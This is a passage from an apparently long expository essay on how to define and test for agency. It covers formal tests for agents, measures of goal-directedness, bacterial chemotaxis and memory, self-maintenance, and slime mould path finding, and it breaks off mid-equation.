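If all the paths are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of their number. When the force is calculated from paths two steps long, it pushes a particle on square 2 towards the middle. When the paths are only one step long, it doesn't, because there are two paths from square 2 and two from square 3. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle moved to the centre of its box, and a cart swung a hanging pendulum upright and kept it there. They connected such behaviour with intelligence.

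But the particle on square 2 hasn't touched a wall. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its molecules actually jostle between arrangements, whereas paths that a particle never takes can't push it. Real gas molecules spread through a box instead of gathering in the middle. In the simulations, the computer worked out the possible futures and then applied the force. A physical system that behaved this way would need some mechanism to do both.

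The least-action principle can describe the ball's motion and leave the mechanism open because that motion also follows from a local law, ÿ = −g, which refers only to the present. The causal entropic force has no such local equivalent unless the system carries some model of its surroundings, so the proposal can't describe what intelligent systems do and leave the mechanism open in the same way. For systems with such a model, keeping options open may be quite a good policy. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues cite work on a similar rule, the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents explore as wide a range of paths as they can. These agents can perform as well as reward-maximising agents, and their behaviour is much more varied.

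### Changing what an act does

Moving the walker's target was an informal version of an experiment that Kenton and colleagues make precise in *Discovering Agents*. Their test, which the thermostat failed, is whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can try to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that tries to go right gets it 70% of the time. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, or usually puts the cheese on the left, trying to go left becomes better. A mouse that learns of the change over repeated trials will switch.

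Kenton and colleagues draw this as a graph with two layers. One layer contains events, such as the mouse's move and its finding the cheese, and the other contains the rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is and the mouse's decision rule. For an agent, arrows in the second layer run from the rules for later events to the rule for an earlier one. These arrows formalize the point that steering depends on the future.

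Two further experiments help interpret the arrows. In the first, the experimenter disconnects the mouse's move from all its effects. A decision rule that responded for the sake of those effects should then stop responding. In the second, the experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse should then stop adapting to the ice, which would show that position mattered to it only as a means of finding the cheese.

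The steered walker might not count as an agent either. When b moves to −4 and the walker senses this, its push changes from 2 to −2, but it still follows the same rule, (b − x)/(T − t). If someone reverses the engine, a walker with a fixed rule moves away from its target, like the room with the reversed heater. A walker that noticed the change and reversed its pushes would count as an agent. Moving the target is therefore enough to detect steering, but not to establish agency in this sense.

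The proof that the method identifies agents correctly assumes that they always respond optimally to changes they know about, but real mice do not. It also assumes that the agents' goals are suitably separate. Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a human and a robot that share one goal, and acknowledge that it wrongly merges them into a single agent.

### Which description predicts better?

Often one can't rewire a system and has only a record of its inputs and outputs. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues use such a record to compare two kinds of description. A "device" description specifies how the system responds to each input, while an "agent" description specifies a goal and has the system mostly take the best action for reaching it. They start with equal odds on the two kinds, then use Bayes' rule to update the odds according to how well each kind predicts the outputs.

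They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices were rules for choosing a direction based on the triangle's last move and whatever is in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules, even without randomness. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1.

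Less efficient behaviour can be stronger evidence of agency. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the evidence favoured the agent description by nearly 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle following a simple rule was unlikely to stumble on it. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. The evidence strongly favoured an agent description that allowed changes of goal, but would have counted heavily against one that didn't.

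The triangle also moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Neither description predicted its moves well, but the method includes no third option. An unsteered walker would presumably get a similar result, unless someone had selected it for where it finished.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system instead of comparing two descriptions of it. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they use the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the system's competence.

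Take a mouse that can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it, and that goes towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of ½, and its average log-probability is ln ½ = −0.69. The policies that pursue the cheese with varying competence go towards it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where β measures competence. The best predictor has β = ln 2, which makes the probability 80%. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. (A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms.)

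| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

One can read the score as the average evidence each choice provides. At 0.19 nats per choice, the 80% mouse needs about 24 choices to reach odds of 100 to 1 against random movement, while a perfect mouse needs 7. The last two rows look odd because a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring whether the result is likely to be an accident, and they suggest a minus sign for anyone who prefers to count avoidance separately.

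The score is zero for a goal that the system's choices can't affect. It also tends to be lower when the goal is easy. In a small grid world with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal, and between 16 and 22 when two, three or four squares did. More policies do well at an easy task, so success at it is weaker evidence that the system was steering toward the goal.

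For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues compute the predictions backwards from the last decision, as in Bellman's method. Their measure can also be applied to the random walkers. Suppose an unsteered walker moves one square left or right at each of ten steps, and a selector keeps only the walks that finish 6 squares to the right. Every walk kept has 8 of its 10 steps to the right, or 80%. Someone who mistook these walks for a representative sample and tested them for the goal "finish at +6" would get a score of ln(1024/45), or 3.1 nats, because 45 of the 1,024 possible walks end there. This score is minus the logarithm of the chance that an unsteered walk is kept, which is also the minimum steering needed to guarantee that finish.

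Counting all the walkers would bring the score back to zero. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure requires running policies in the environment, because observational data aren't enough. They also warn that a goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may fail in another, and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate real goals from spurious ones. But they object that *Discovering Agents* never says what makes something a rule rather than an event. One can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for the rules, and the method finds an agent only when those variables are included.

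### Can behaviour ever be enough?

Kagan and colleagues think that behaviour alone can't establish agency. They consider the usual practice circular, because if people infer agency only from behaviour, "agency" comes to mean that behaviour. They also point out that circumstances can hide a capacity. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad luck, and a brain keeps its capacities when its body can't carry out what it intends.

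They propose classifying systems by how they transform what they receive:

- Class I systems react without memory. The output is the input multiplied by some gain, plus noise. The gain may change over time, but not because of the input. An ordinary resistor is an example.
- Class II systems have internal states that carry information about the past, but they follow a fixed rule. An example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it.
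- Class III systems change their own rule. After each output, the system uses that output to update the rule it will apply to the next input. An example is a memristor with added circuits that slowly adjust its sensitivity according to its recent activity.

Kagan and colleagues argue that an agent must belong to Class III, but that belonging to it is not sufficient for agency.

The steered walker on an open line belongs to Class I. Its input is the error b − x, and its gain is 1/(T − t), which changes with the clock, not with the error. So a system can steer as well as the mathematics allows and still lack what Kagan and colleagues require. A walker that learned to cope with a reversed engine would be in Class III, and Kenton and colleagues would also count it as an agent. But Class III requires only that the rule change in response to the system's own activity, whether or not the change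 helps the system reach a goal.

The two groups of walkers produce identical films, so watching them, even forever, can't tell them apart. Moving the target can, without anyone looking inside a walker. Similarly, playing many more hands would reveal the better poker player. Kagan and colleagues' own tests also observe behaviour under chosen inputs. They feed a varying signal into computer models of the three classes and plot the output against the input. The Class I model, a simple thermostat, gives fixed straight lines. The memristor traces the same loop repeatedly, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifts. Their argument about behaviour is therefore convincing against passive observation, but much less so against experiments.

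The line between a state and a rule is also hard to draw. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations, so one could count it as another internal state, which would give the device a fixed rule and put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues likewise treat the ordinary memristor's changing resistance as part of its state. They also list thermostats as examples of both Class I and Class II. This ambiguity resembles the frame dependence that Abel and colleagues described, although Kagan and colleagues reject that view because they want agency to be an objective feature of a system.

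### What the tests give for a rock

Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It is as good at stopping the water as anything designed for the purpose, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The tests treat it, or a similar rock, as follows:

| Test | Result for a rock | What the test presupposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Discovering Agents* | Not an agent | Someone has chosen the variables and can change the effects of the system's outputs in ways it could learn about |
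| *Agents and Devices* | Depends on the rival descriptions | The system has known inputs and outputs, and the observer has a list of goals and devices with prior odds |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Zero if it has only one option | Someone has chosen the decisions and the possible goals, and can run other policies |
| Kagan and colleagues | Class I or II, so not an agent | Inputs and outputs are identifiable, and states are distinct from rules |

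Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison in *Agents and Devices* could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. The formulas for the grid support this objection. Suppose the rock has four possible outputs at each of 25 steps and always gives the one that blocks the pipe. Suppose also that its surroundings always look the same and that blocking the pipe is one of four candidate goals. The agent description then gives the record a probability of about 1 in 104, and the device description about 1 in 3,276, so the odds are about 31 to 1 that the rock is an agent. The device description does worse because it spreads its probability over every possible pattern of response. Orseau and colleagues also consider giving more weight to simpler devices. This would reduce the odds, and could reverse them, because a device that always does the same thing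 is about as simple as a device can be.

The score of MacDermott and colleagues can be no higher than the logarithm of the number of options, so a system with only one option can't score above 0. But if someone treats the marble in its bowl as choosing between left and right at each moment, with the bottom as its goal, then without noise it always moves towards the bottom. It therefore scores the full 0.69 nats per choice, more than the 80% mouse. A measure of goal-directedness can reasonably give the marble a high score, since it does reliably reach the bottom. This would be a fault in a measure of agency, but MacDermott and colleagues describe goal-directedness as only one critical part of agency.

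Kagan and colleagues don't discuss rocks, but their nearest example is the resistor, which is in Class I. A magnetic rock would rank higher, in Class II, because its magnetisation depends on the fields it has been in before, and they take such dependence as a sign of memory.

Looking for beliefs inside a system raises the same difficulties. Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), ask whether a machine's internal states can be consistently read as beliefs about a decision problem in which only part of the situation is observable. They ignore how the machine came into being, so unlike Kenton and colleagues, they don't need to consider its designer. But they note that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing the world through its internal states, in which case its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

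Several of these results depend on the number of options, which none of the tests determines. Someone has to decide beforehand whether staying put is one of several options for a rock, or whether the rock has no options at all. Physics gives some guidance. A steered walker has an engine, and switching it off leaves the walker unsteered, whereas a rock in a pipe has nothing comparable to switch off.

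## A swimming bacterium: memory, context and self-maintenance

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, such as the amino acids aspartate and serine, a behaviour known as chemotaxis. The steered walker needed something to supply its target, but no part of the bacterium stores a destination. The bacterium also builds and repairs the equipment it steers with. Many writers who deny that a thermostat is an agent accept that the bacterium is one, though they disagree about which of its features makes it an agent.

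### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and swims by rotating roughly six thin, helical flagella. When their motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path in a movement called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. It then sets off in a new direction, on average 68° from the old one, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*.

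In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published tracks of single cells, recorded with a microscope that followed them automatically. In one track, which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, the cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21.2 µm/s. A mutant incapable of chemotaxis made a single run in 7.2 seconds.

In *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Berg (1988) reports that runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about 0.1 seconds. In a food gradient, runs that happen to go towards more food get longer, while runs towards less food last about as long as they would without a gradient. Berg therefore calls the bacterium an "optimist".

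Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 µm/s, with uphill runs of 1.2 seconds and downhill runs of 1 second. One run each way, including the tumbles, takes 2.4 seconds and gains 4 µm, so the cell drifts uphill at about 1.7 µm/s. Berg's three-dimensional simulation, with the cell's sensitivity set to its best value, happened to give the same drift. At that rate a cell climbs a millimetre in about ten minutes. Its tumbles are random, so it never picks a good direction and steers only by running a little longer when conditions are improving.

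### Four seconds of memory

To measure how a cell detects improvement, researchers attached cells to glass by the stub of one flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell's body instead of the flagellum. They released tiny pulses of attractant from a nearby pipette. After each pulse, anticlockwise turning was more likely than usual for about a second and less likely than usual for the next three.

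Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, also tried steps, ramps and waves of attractant. Allowing for thresholds, they found that one rule fitted all the results. The cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before that a negative weight, and responds to the difference.

A simplified version of this rule takes the average concentration over the last second and subtracts the average over the three seconds before that. If the concentration is constant, the difference is zero. If it rises steadily by g per second, the two averages equal the concentrations 0.5 and 2.5 seconds ago, so the difference is 2g. The response therefore depends on how fast the concentration is changing, whatever its level. A cell swimming straight at 20 µm/s compares places 40 µm apart, about 20 times its own length.

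The cell keeps its record of the past on its receptor proteins. When attractant binds to them, tumbling becomes less likely. Over the next few seconds an enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which cancels the effect, and another enzyme removes them when the attractant declines. Let c be the concentration outside and m the concentration that the methyl groups record, in the same units. If m catches up with c over a time τ, then

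$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{c-m}{\tau}$$

and the cell lengthens its runs in proportion to c − m. After a sudden rise in c, this difference shrinks to zero as m catches up. During a steady rise, m lags behind by gτ, so setting τ to 2 seconds reproduces the result of the two averages.

This is a form of integral control, like the thermostat that uses accumulated error. It returns the cell's tumbling rate, not its food supply, to a set point. The cell can climb only because the correction is slow. If m caught up instantly, c − m would always be zero and uphill runs would be no longer than downhill ones.

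Segall and colleagues also tested mutants that lacked both methylation enzymes. These cells weighted the past second much as normal cells do, but didn't compare it with the seconds before and failed to adapt to small steps for as long as 12 seconds. So the methyl groups are a memory in the full sense, since the cell behaves differently without them.

Another mutant's memory extended back at least 40 seconds, but a longer memory isn't necessarily better. Berg points out that averaging for longer reduces noise, but a cell that averaged over several tumbles would be using information about directions it was no longer swimming in. Longer runs wouldn't solve this, because the jostling of water molecules can turn the cell by 90° within ten seconds. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* derives the shape of the response from a different trade-off,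 between moving up the gradient quickly at first and gathering at the peak later. The best response for gathering at the peak would initially take cells down the gradient.

### Size and speed

The cell could in principle do without a memory by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. One difficulty is noise, because if molecules arrive at random, a count of N molecules is uncertain by about √N. Suppose the concentration rises by 0.05% per micrometre. It then differs by 0.1% between the ends of a cell 2 µm long, and by 2% between places 40 µm apart. To make the uncertainty as small as the difference, the cell would have to count a million molecules when comparing its ends, but only 2,500 when comparing the more distant places.

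Another reason, according to Berg, is that a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules at its front than at its back, because it is moving into them. If it compared absorption at its two ends, every direction it swam would seem to lead toward a higher concentration.

Brown and Berg confirmed in 1974 that *E. coli* compares concentrations over time. They used an enzyme to produce an attractant evenly throughout the fluid, so no direction was better than any other. All the cells' runs got longer, whichever way they were swimming. Like the candle under the thermostat's sensor, the enzyme produced the signal without the condition it normally indicates.

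Wheeler, Foster and Durham (2024), in *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*, found that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can sense a chemical gradient along its body. Biologists had long thought bacteria were too small to do this. The bacterium can pull itself across a surface with hair-like filaments, at about a ten-thousandth of its swimming speed. It takes about a minute to respond to a gradient, and in that time it usually moves less than a fifth of its length.

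Wheeler and colleagues passed a gradient about 1.6 metres long over such cells. The concentration changed over time about as much as in earlier experiments where the cells followed a gradient, but the difference between each cell's ends was some 16,000 times smaller. The cells reversed direction as often as they did in a constant concentration. The researchers then repeatedly switched the direction of a steep gradient across stationary cells. A fluorescent protein that normally gathers at a moving cell's front showed that these cells could sense the difference in concentration along their bodies. *A computational model for how cells choose temporal or spatial sensing* likewise finds that the choice depends partly on the ratio of a cell's speed to its diameter, not on size alone.

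This makes memory a doubtful requirement for agency. *E. coli* needs a record of past concentrations because it is small and fast. A crawling *P. aeruginosa* can follow a gradient using only present differences in concentration, though its slow response may well depend on other internal states. Calling *E. coli* an agent but not *P. aeruginosa* would be strange, since both move towards food and differ mainly in how they detect it.

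### A droplet in a maze

Like bacteria, non-living things may be able to follow a gradient without remembering past concentrations. *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) describes oil droplets that swim through water containing surfactant, a soap-like substance. The experimenters released droplets at one end of a small maze and put solid surfactant at the other. The dissolving surfactant created a gradient, with concentration increasing along the shortest route to the exit and decreasing along dead ends and detours. Droplets followed the shortest route. In a control experiment without a gradient, they wandered through the whole maze.

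Differences in surface tension steer the droplet. The tension is lower on the side with more fresh surfactant, so the surface flows away from that side and the droplet moves towards it. This requires no internal record of earlier concentrations. A simpler kind of droplet has no chemical fuel and moves only in an imposed gradient. *Droplets*, a review, describes its motion as closest to that of a ball rolling down a hill.

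*Self-propulsion of chemically-active droplets* (2022) explains that a self-propelled droplet can still be affected by its own past. The droplet leaves a trail of used surfactant, which raises the surface tension and pushes it away from places it has recently visited. The trail is in the water, so it isn't the droplet's memory by the definition used here. Replacing the water would remove the trail, but a bacterium moved to fresh water would keep its methyl groups.

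External traces can serve much the same function as memory, though. *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (2026) reports that droplets can also get through a maze by "chemical echolocation", which it distinguishes from following a source at the exit. A droplet's own products would tend to build up in a dead end and push it back out, even though the droplet has stored nothing internally.

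The 1974 experiment would distinguish this droplet from *E. coli*. Raising the surfactant concentration evenly would not steer the droplet, because it would create no difference across the droplet's surface, whereas raising an attractant's concentration evenly lengthens the bacterium's runs. But the experiment wouldn't distinguish the droplet from a crawling *P. aeruginosa*. If both bacteria are agents and the droplet isn't, the reason must be something other than a memory of past concentrations.

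### Same chemical, different response

Adaptation gives *E. coli* a simple form of context dependence. A cell that has just arrived from a place with less attractant makes longer runs than one that has already spent a minute at the same concentration. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* calls the adaptation perfect because the tumbling rate depends only on concentration changes within the cell's memory, not on the absolute concentration.

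Adaptation also keeps a very sensitive system from saturating. By Berg's figures, when attractant binds to one more of the cell's roughly 600 aspartate receptors, the probability of anticlockwise turning temporarily rises by about 0.1. That probability is normally about 0.5 in tethered cells, so about five extra bound molecules would raise it to 1. Without adaptation, a cell in a moderately rich place could not respond to a richer one.

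Whether the cell can use a chemical is a different kind of context, and it does not affect the pathway described so far. In the pipette experiments, cells responded to α-methylaspartate, which resembles aspartate but which they cannot use as food. Most earlier models of chemotaxis assumed that metabolism plays no part. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) instead simulates a protocell whose metabolism controls its behaviour. The protocell's tendency to keep swimming depends on how its own chemical reactions are going, so it should swim towards a chemical only when that chemical affects those reactions.

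*Behavioral metabolution*, by the same researchers, considers a cell that encounters a new compound, which activates a new metabolic pathway. Because metabolism influences swimming, the cell's behaviour reflects the compound's value immediately, without its descendants first having to evolve a receptor. The paper calls this an "in-the-moment, intrinsic evaluation" of a new situation.

The simulations show what such an organisation could do, but not how much real bacteria rely on it. Both *E. coli* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* show signs of using the two kinds of control. Each kind makes up for a weakness in the other, because a receptor can't respond to an unfamiliar food and metabolism can't respond to a chemical until the chemical has affected the cell.

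### Where the bacterium qualifies

Abel and colleagues took three conditions from Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde: having a boundary, being a source of activity and having norms. Militello (2019), in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, treats these as enough for agency, and *E. coli* seems to meet all three. It makes the membrane that encloses it, it powers the motors that move it, and it can survive in some of the places it can swim to but not in others.

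The second condition is less clear than it looks. Militello describes *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that lives in termites. It has four flagella of its own, but it moves because bacteria attached to its surface swim in coordination. If antibiotics remove these bacteria, it can't move at all. The source of its movement could arguably be the bacteria or the whole partnership, but hardly *Mixotricha* alone.

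Alvaro Moreno says that a minimal agent has a metabolism that produces a regulatory subsystem, which operates with some independence from the metabolism and adjusts how the organism acts on its environment. Militello quotes his remark that an agent is able "not just to avoid negative tendencies, but to actively seek to improve its situation". *E. coli* fits Moreno's account well, since its metabolism makes the receptors and methylation enzymes, which operate on their own timescale.

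However, Moreno's requirement seems to conflict with Egbert and colleagues' model. In their protocell, metabolism controls movement directly, so there may be no separate subsystem. Yet this protocell has the better claim to act on its own norms, because its behaviour depends on how well it is maintaining itself, whereas a signalling pathway independent of metabolism can keep a cell swimming towards something useless. Either the separate subsystem or the dependence on self-maintenance may matter more, but they can't both be what makes bacteria agents if each can occur without the other.

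Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, think Moreno defines agency too narrowly. He restricts it to an organism's interactions with its environment, while they include every activity by which the organism maintains itself. For example, when a cell's membrane becomes too stiff, the cell adds fats that make it more fluid. They count this as agency, so on their view even a bacterium that never moves is an agent. Their account easily covers all life, partly because they define agency as the autonomous activity that maintains life.

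Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, describes Tyler Burge's "primitive agency" as behaviour by the whole organism that serves a function. A swimming bacterium would seem to qualify, but a beating heart wouldn't, although Okasha's minimal concept includes it. Fermín Fulda also regards bacteria as agents, and argues that they don't need minds to be agents. He describes agency ecologically, as a goal-directed system's capacity to respond to its surroundings as affordances, meaning opportunities for action or obstacles to it. Sugar, for example, is an opportunity for a cell that can move towards it and use it, but not for a stone in the same water.

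Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell propose several criteria for agency, including activity that starts from within, persistence over time and dependence on the system's own history. They treat each as a matter of degree rather than drawing a single dividing line, so *E. coli* can score highly on one and modestly on another. Such a profile is informative, but it doesn't determine how much of each a system needs to count as an agent.

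Desmond sets a stricter standard, arguing that goal-directed behaviour isn't sufficient for agency because natural selection may have already fixed how the organism responds to each stimulus. In his view, agency begins when an organism's inherited goals conflict and don't determine what it should do. A gazelle grazing as a lion approaches must weigh food against safety, and Desmond calls this weighing deliberation, whether or not it involves conscious thought.

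Desmond then applies the idea to *E. coli*. Its Tar receptor responds to aspartate as an attractant and to some metal ions as repellents, while its Tsr receptor responds to serine as an attractant and to leucine as a repellent. The receptors form arrays in which the state of one affects the output of the others. Desmond says the cell can pause when its receptors receive conflicting signals. He leaves open whether the cell itself then resolves the conflict, but suggests that agency would be supported if the arrangement of a cell's receptors turned out to be unique to that cell and not inherited.

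That evidence would not be enough, since two cells might have different arrays only because they assembled their proteins with random variation. One would then swim left and the other right for reasons that selection hadn't fixed, but neither cell would have weighed those reasons. Desmond says that a random choice isn't deliberation, so he would also need to show that the array combines the signals in a way that takes account of the cell's situation.

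### Why an agent might have to anticipate

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate four properties that discussions of agency often run together. Their starting point is that an organism continually rebuilds its own constraints, meaning the enzymes, membranes and other structures that channel its chemistry. (They use "goal-directedness" more narrowly than it has been used here, for maintaining the organism's own viability.)

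| Property | What the system does | What falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs in order to continue | A flame or a vortex |
| Goal-directedness | Favours states that keep it viable, despite disturbances | Settling into equilibrium, or pursuing a goal assigned from outside |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its environment using an internal structure that anticipates | Fixed feedback control |
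| Open-endedness | Changes which things can matter to it | Adjusting parameters within a fixed range of possibilities |

They require anticipation for agency because a system could maintain itself without it, just by undoing disturbances after they occur. In their view, an agent acts in light of what hasn't happened yet. They also argue that autonomy becomes anticipatory over time, so living things needn't acquire this ability separately. A cell's constraints act, decay and get replaced at different rates, so its present activity always depends on traces of its earlier organisation.

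The last step needs more argument, because a trace of the past, such as a scratch on a stone, isn't automatically an anticipation of the future. *E. coli*'s methyl groups are a better candidate. When the concentration has been rising, the cell continues its run, which helps only if the concentration keeps rising. Its behaviour therefore relies on the next second resembling the last few. Whether this counts as anticipation depends on how strict the definition is, and López-Díaz and Gershenson don't require a model that looks many steps ahead.

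López-Díaz and Gershenson propose two measures of anticipation, which may well give different results for *E. coli*. The first is how much an internal state improves predictions of the system's action once its surroundings and history are known. The 

concentrations over the last four seconds almost determine the methylation level, so knowing the level as well would add little. The second is how much the internal state improves predictions of the system's future viability beyond what present conditions allow, and whether disrupting that state impairs adaptive action. The bacterium should score higher here, because the methylation level helps to show whether a cell is moving toward higher concentrations, and mutants without the enzymes that adjust it can't compare present concentrations with past ones. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their measures as preliminary and say that no single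 one is sufficient.

They also reject the idea that all kinds of organisation can be ranked on a single scale. One kind ranks above another only if it keeps all of the other's relations, whether or not it adds more, so some pairs have no ranking. They discuss synthetic polymer vesicles that grow and reproduce, which are closer to living things than a thermostat is in one respect but show little sign of anticipation. A machine might predict well without producing any of its own parts. Neither the vesicles nor such a machine would rank above the other, so agency could have definite requirements even if no single scale measures it.

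### The objection from mechanism

According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, DiFrisco and Gawne object to special explanations of biological agency because "agency" tends to be a label for behaviour that biologists don't yet fully understand, and because experiments can't show the label to be wrong. The objection is especially strong for bacterial chemotaxis, which biologists understand unusually well. Berg simulated cells using the measured response curve, random tumbles and the jostling of the water, with no reference to a goal, and the cells climbed the gradient.

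López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that mechanisms remain indispensable, but that a complete explanation must also cover how the system maintains them. This leads to experiments in which researchers interrupt a structure that a behaviour depends on and see whether the system restores it. A bacterium grows new flagella if its old ones are sheared off, but a thermostat doesn't replace a lost metal strip. They say that evidence against their theory would include finding that systems they class as strongly agentive only ever adjust the settings of a fixed control system.

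This is a good answer to the charge that claims about agency can't be tested. It is a weaker answer to the charge that they add nothing to mechanistic explanation, because regrowing a flagellum is also a mechanism, made up of genes and proteins. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the result of every such experiment and still not need the word "agent". Rosslenbroich and colleagues are more open to the charge of untestability, because they explicitly separate agency from causal explanation, which makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it.

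Calling something an agent is useful if it supports predictions that a list of parts would not readily suggest. Egbert and colleagues' protocell is a possible example. If its behaviour depends on how well its metabolism is doing, we can predict that it will respond appropriately to a useful chemical that nobody has tested, without first finding a receptor for it. The same prediction would be unreliable for the receptor-based behaviour of real bacteria. Desmond cites a review showing that how strongly a compound attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow. The benefit of treating a bacterium as an agent may therefore differ from one behaviour to another, even within a single cell.

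### Goals of one's own

A bacterium that repeatedly fails to find food will die, so self-maintenance may explain why its goals are its own, while the thermostat's goal is set by people. It is less obvious that a system must maintain itself to act at all.

A hypothetical robot the size of *E. coli* has a battery, a propeller and the bacterium's response curve, but it makes no parts and repairs nothing. It would climb a gradient of aspartate as fast as the bacterium does, and if someone raised the concentration evenly, it would make longer runs in every direction. It would pass every test of steering that the bacterium passes. If swimming towards aspartate is an action of the bacterium, it is hard to see why it isn't also an action of the robot.

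The robot seems definite enough for us to say what swam, because its casing moves as a unit and contains everything that controls its motion. This is a reply to an objection that a defender of self-maintenance could raise, that the robot has no natural boundary and so there is no definite thing to be the agent. The bacterium does have an advantage here, because it produces its own membrane.

Self-maintenance can also occur without much steering. Militello describes *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. It can't swim but has kept some genes for flagella, and probably uses the proteins they encode to transport substances. Its metabolism still sustains it, with the host's help. Rosslenbroich and colleagues would call this agency, but on Moreno's account the bacterium would be an agent only if it acted on its surroundings in some other way.

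A motile oil droplet makes it harder to say what self-maintenance involves. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* models droplets whose fuel reacts with alkaline water to produce surfactant. The surface flows away from wherever the reaction is fastest, which carries the droplet towards conditions that speed up the reaction. The droplet thus tends to preserve the process that moves it. But a faster reaction uses up the fuel sooner, and the droplet doesn't make more. It seems to sustain an activity for a while without sustaining itself, so someone who bases goals on self-maintenance has to say whether a system with goals must sustain itself or only an activity.

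Like Okasha's plankton, a bacterium can steer towards something that doesn't itself benefit it. For example, a cell that climbs a gradient of α-methylaspartate gets no food. The climb is a mistake by the cell's own standard, because the cell has to maintain itself. The robot would make the same climb, but whether it was a mistake would depend on what its builders wanted. This suggests that a system can act without maintaining itself, but that self-maintenance gives it a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes.

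## A slime mould in a trap: moving away from a goal to reach it

A system that follows a gradient stops at the first place where every nearby step leads the wrong way. Suppose the marble in syrup is on a surface with two valleys, whose bottoms are 1 unit and 3 units below the ridge between them. If it starts on the shallow side, it settles at the bottom of the shallow valley. That bottom is a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it but not necessarily the lowest of all.

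To reach the deeper valley, the marble would first have to climb 1 unit. Several writers treat accepting a worse state now for a better one later as a sign of more than gradient following. They call it delayed gratification, after the psychological test that offers one marshmallow now or two later. Levin defines intelligence as competence in moving through a space towards desirable regions without getting trapped in local minima. The space can be physical or consist of a body's possible shapes. Romeo's detour round the wall is clearly a case of delayed gratification, but it is harder to say whether something without a brain is capable of it.

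### A maze solved by relaxation

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends most of its life as a plasmodium, a single large cell with many nuclei and a network of tubes. According to *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, contractions that repeat about every two minutes push fluid back and forth through the tubes, and the cell can rebuild the network within a few hours.

Nakagaki and colleagues (2000) reported in *Intelligence* that the slime mould can find the shortest route between two points in a maze. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) describes how. The plasmodium already filled the whole maze when the experimenters put food at two points. The parts in dead ends shrank first, and then the shortest of the remaining tubes survived. So the plasmodium only had to withdraw from the longer routes, without having to search for the food or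 move away from it.

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, explain this by positive feedback. Flow widens a tube, and a wider tube carries more flow. In their model, each tube has a fixed length L and a conductivity D, which measures how easily fluid passes through it. Fluid flows from one food source to the other at a fixed total rate, which we can set to 1. If P is the pressure difference between the ends of a tube, its flow Q and conductivity obey

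$$Q=\frac{DP}{L},\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=Q^{\mu}-D$$

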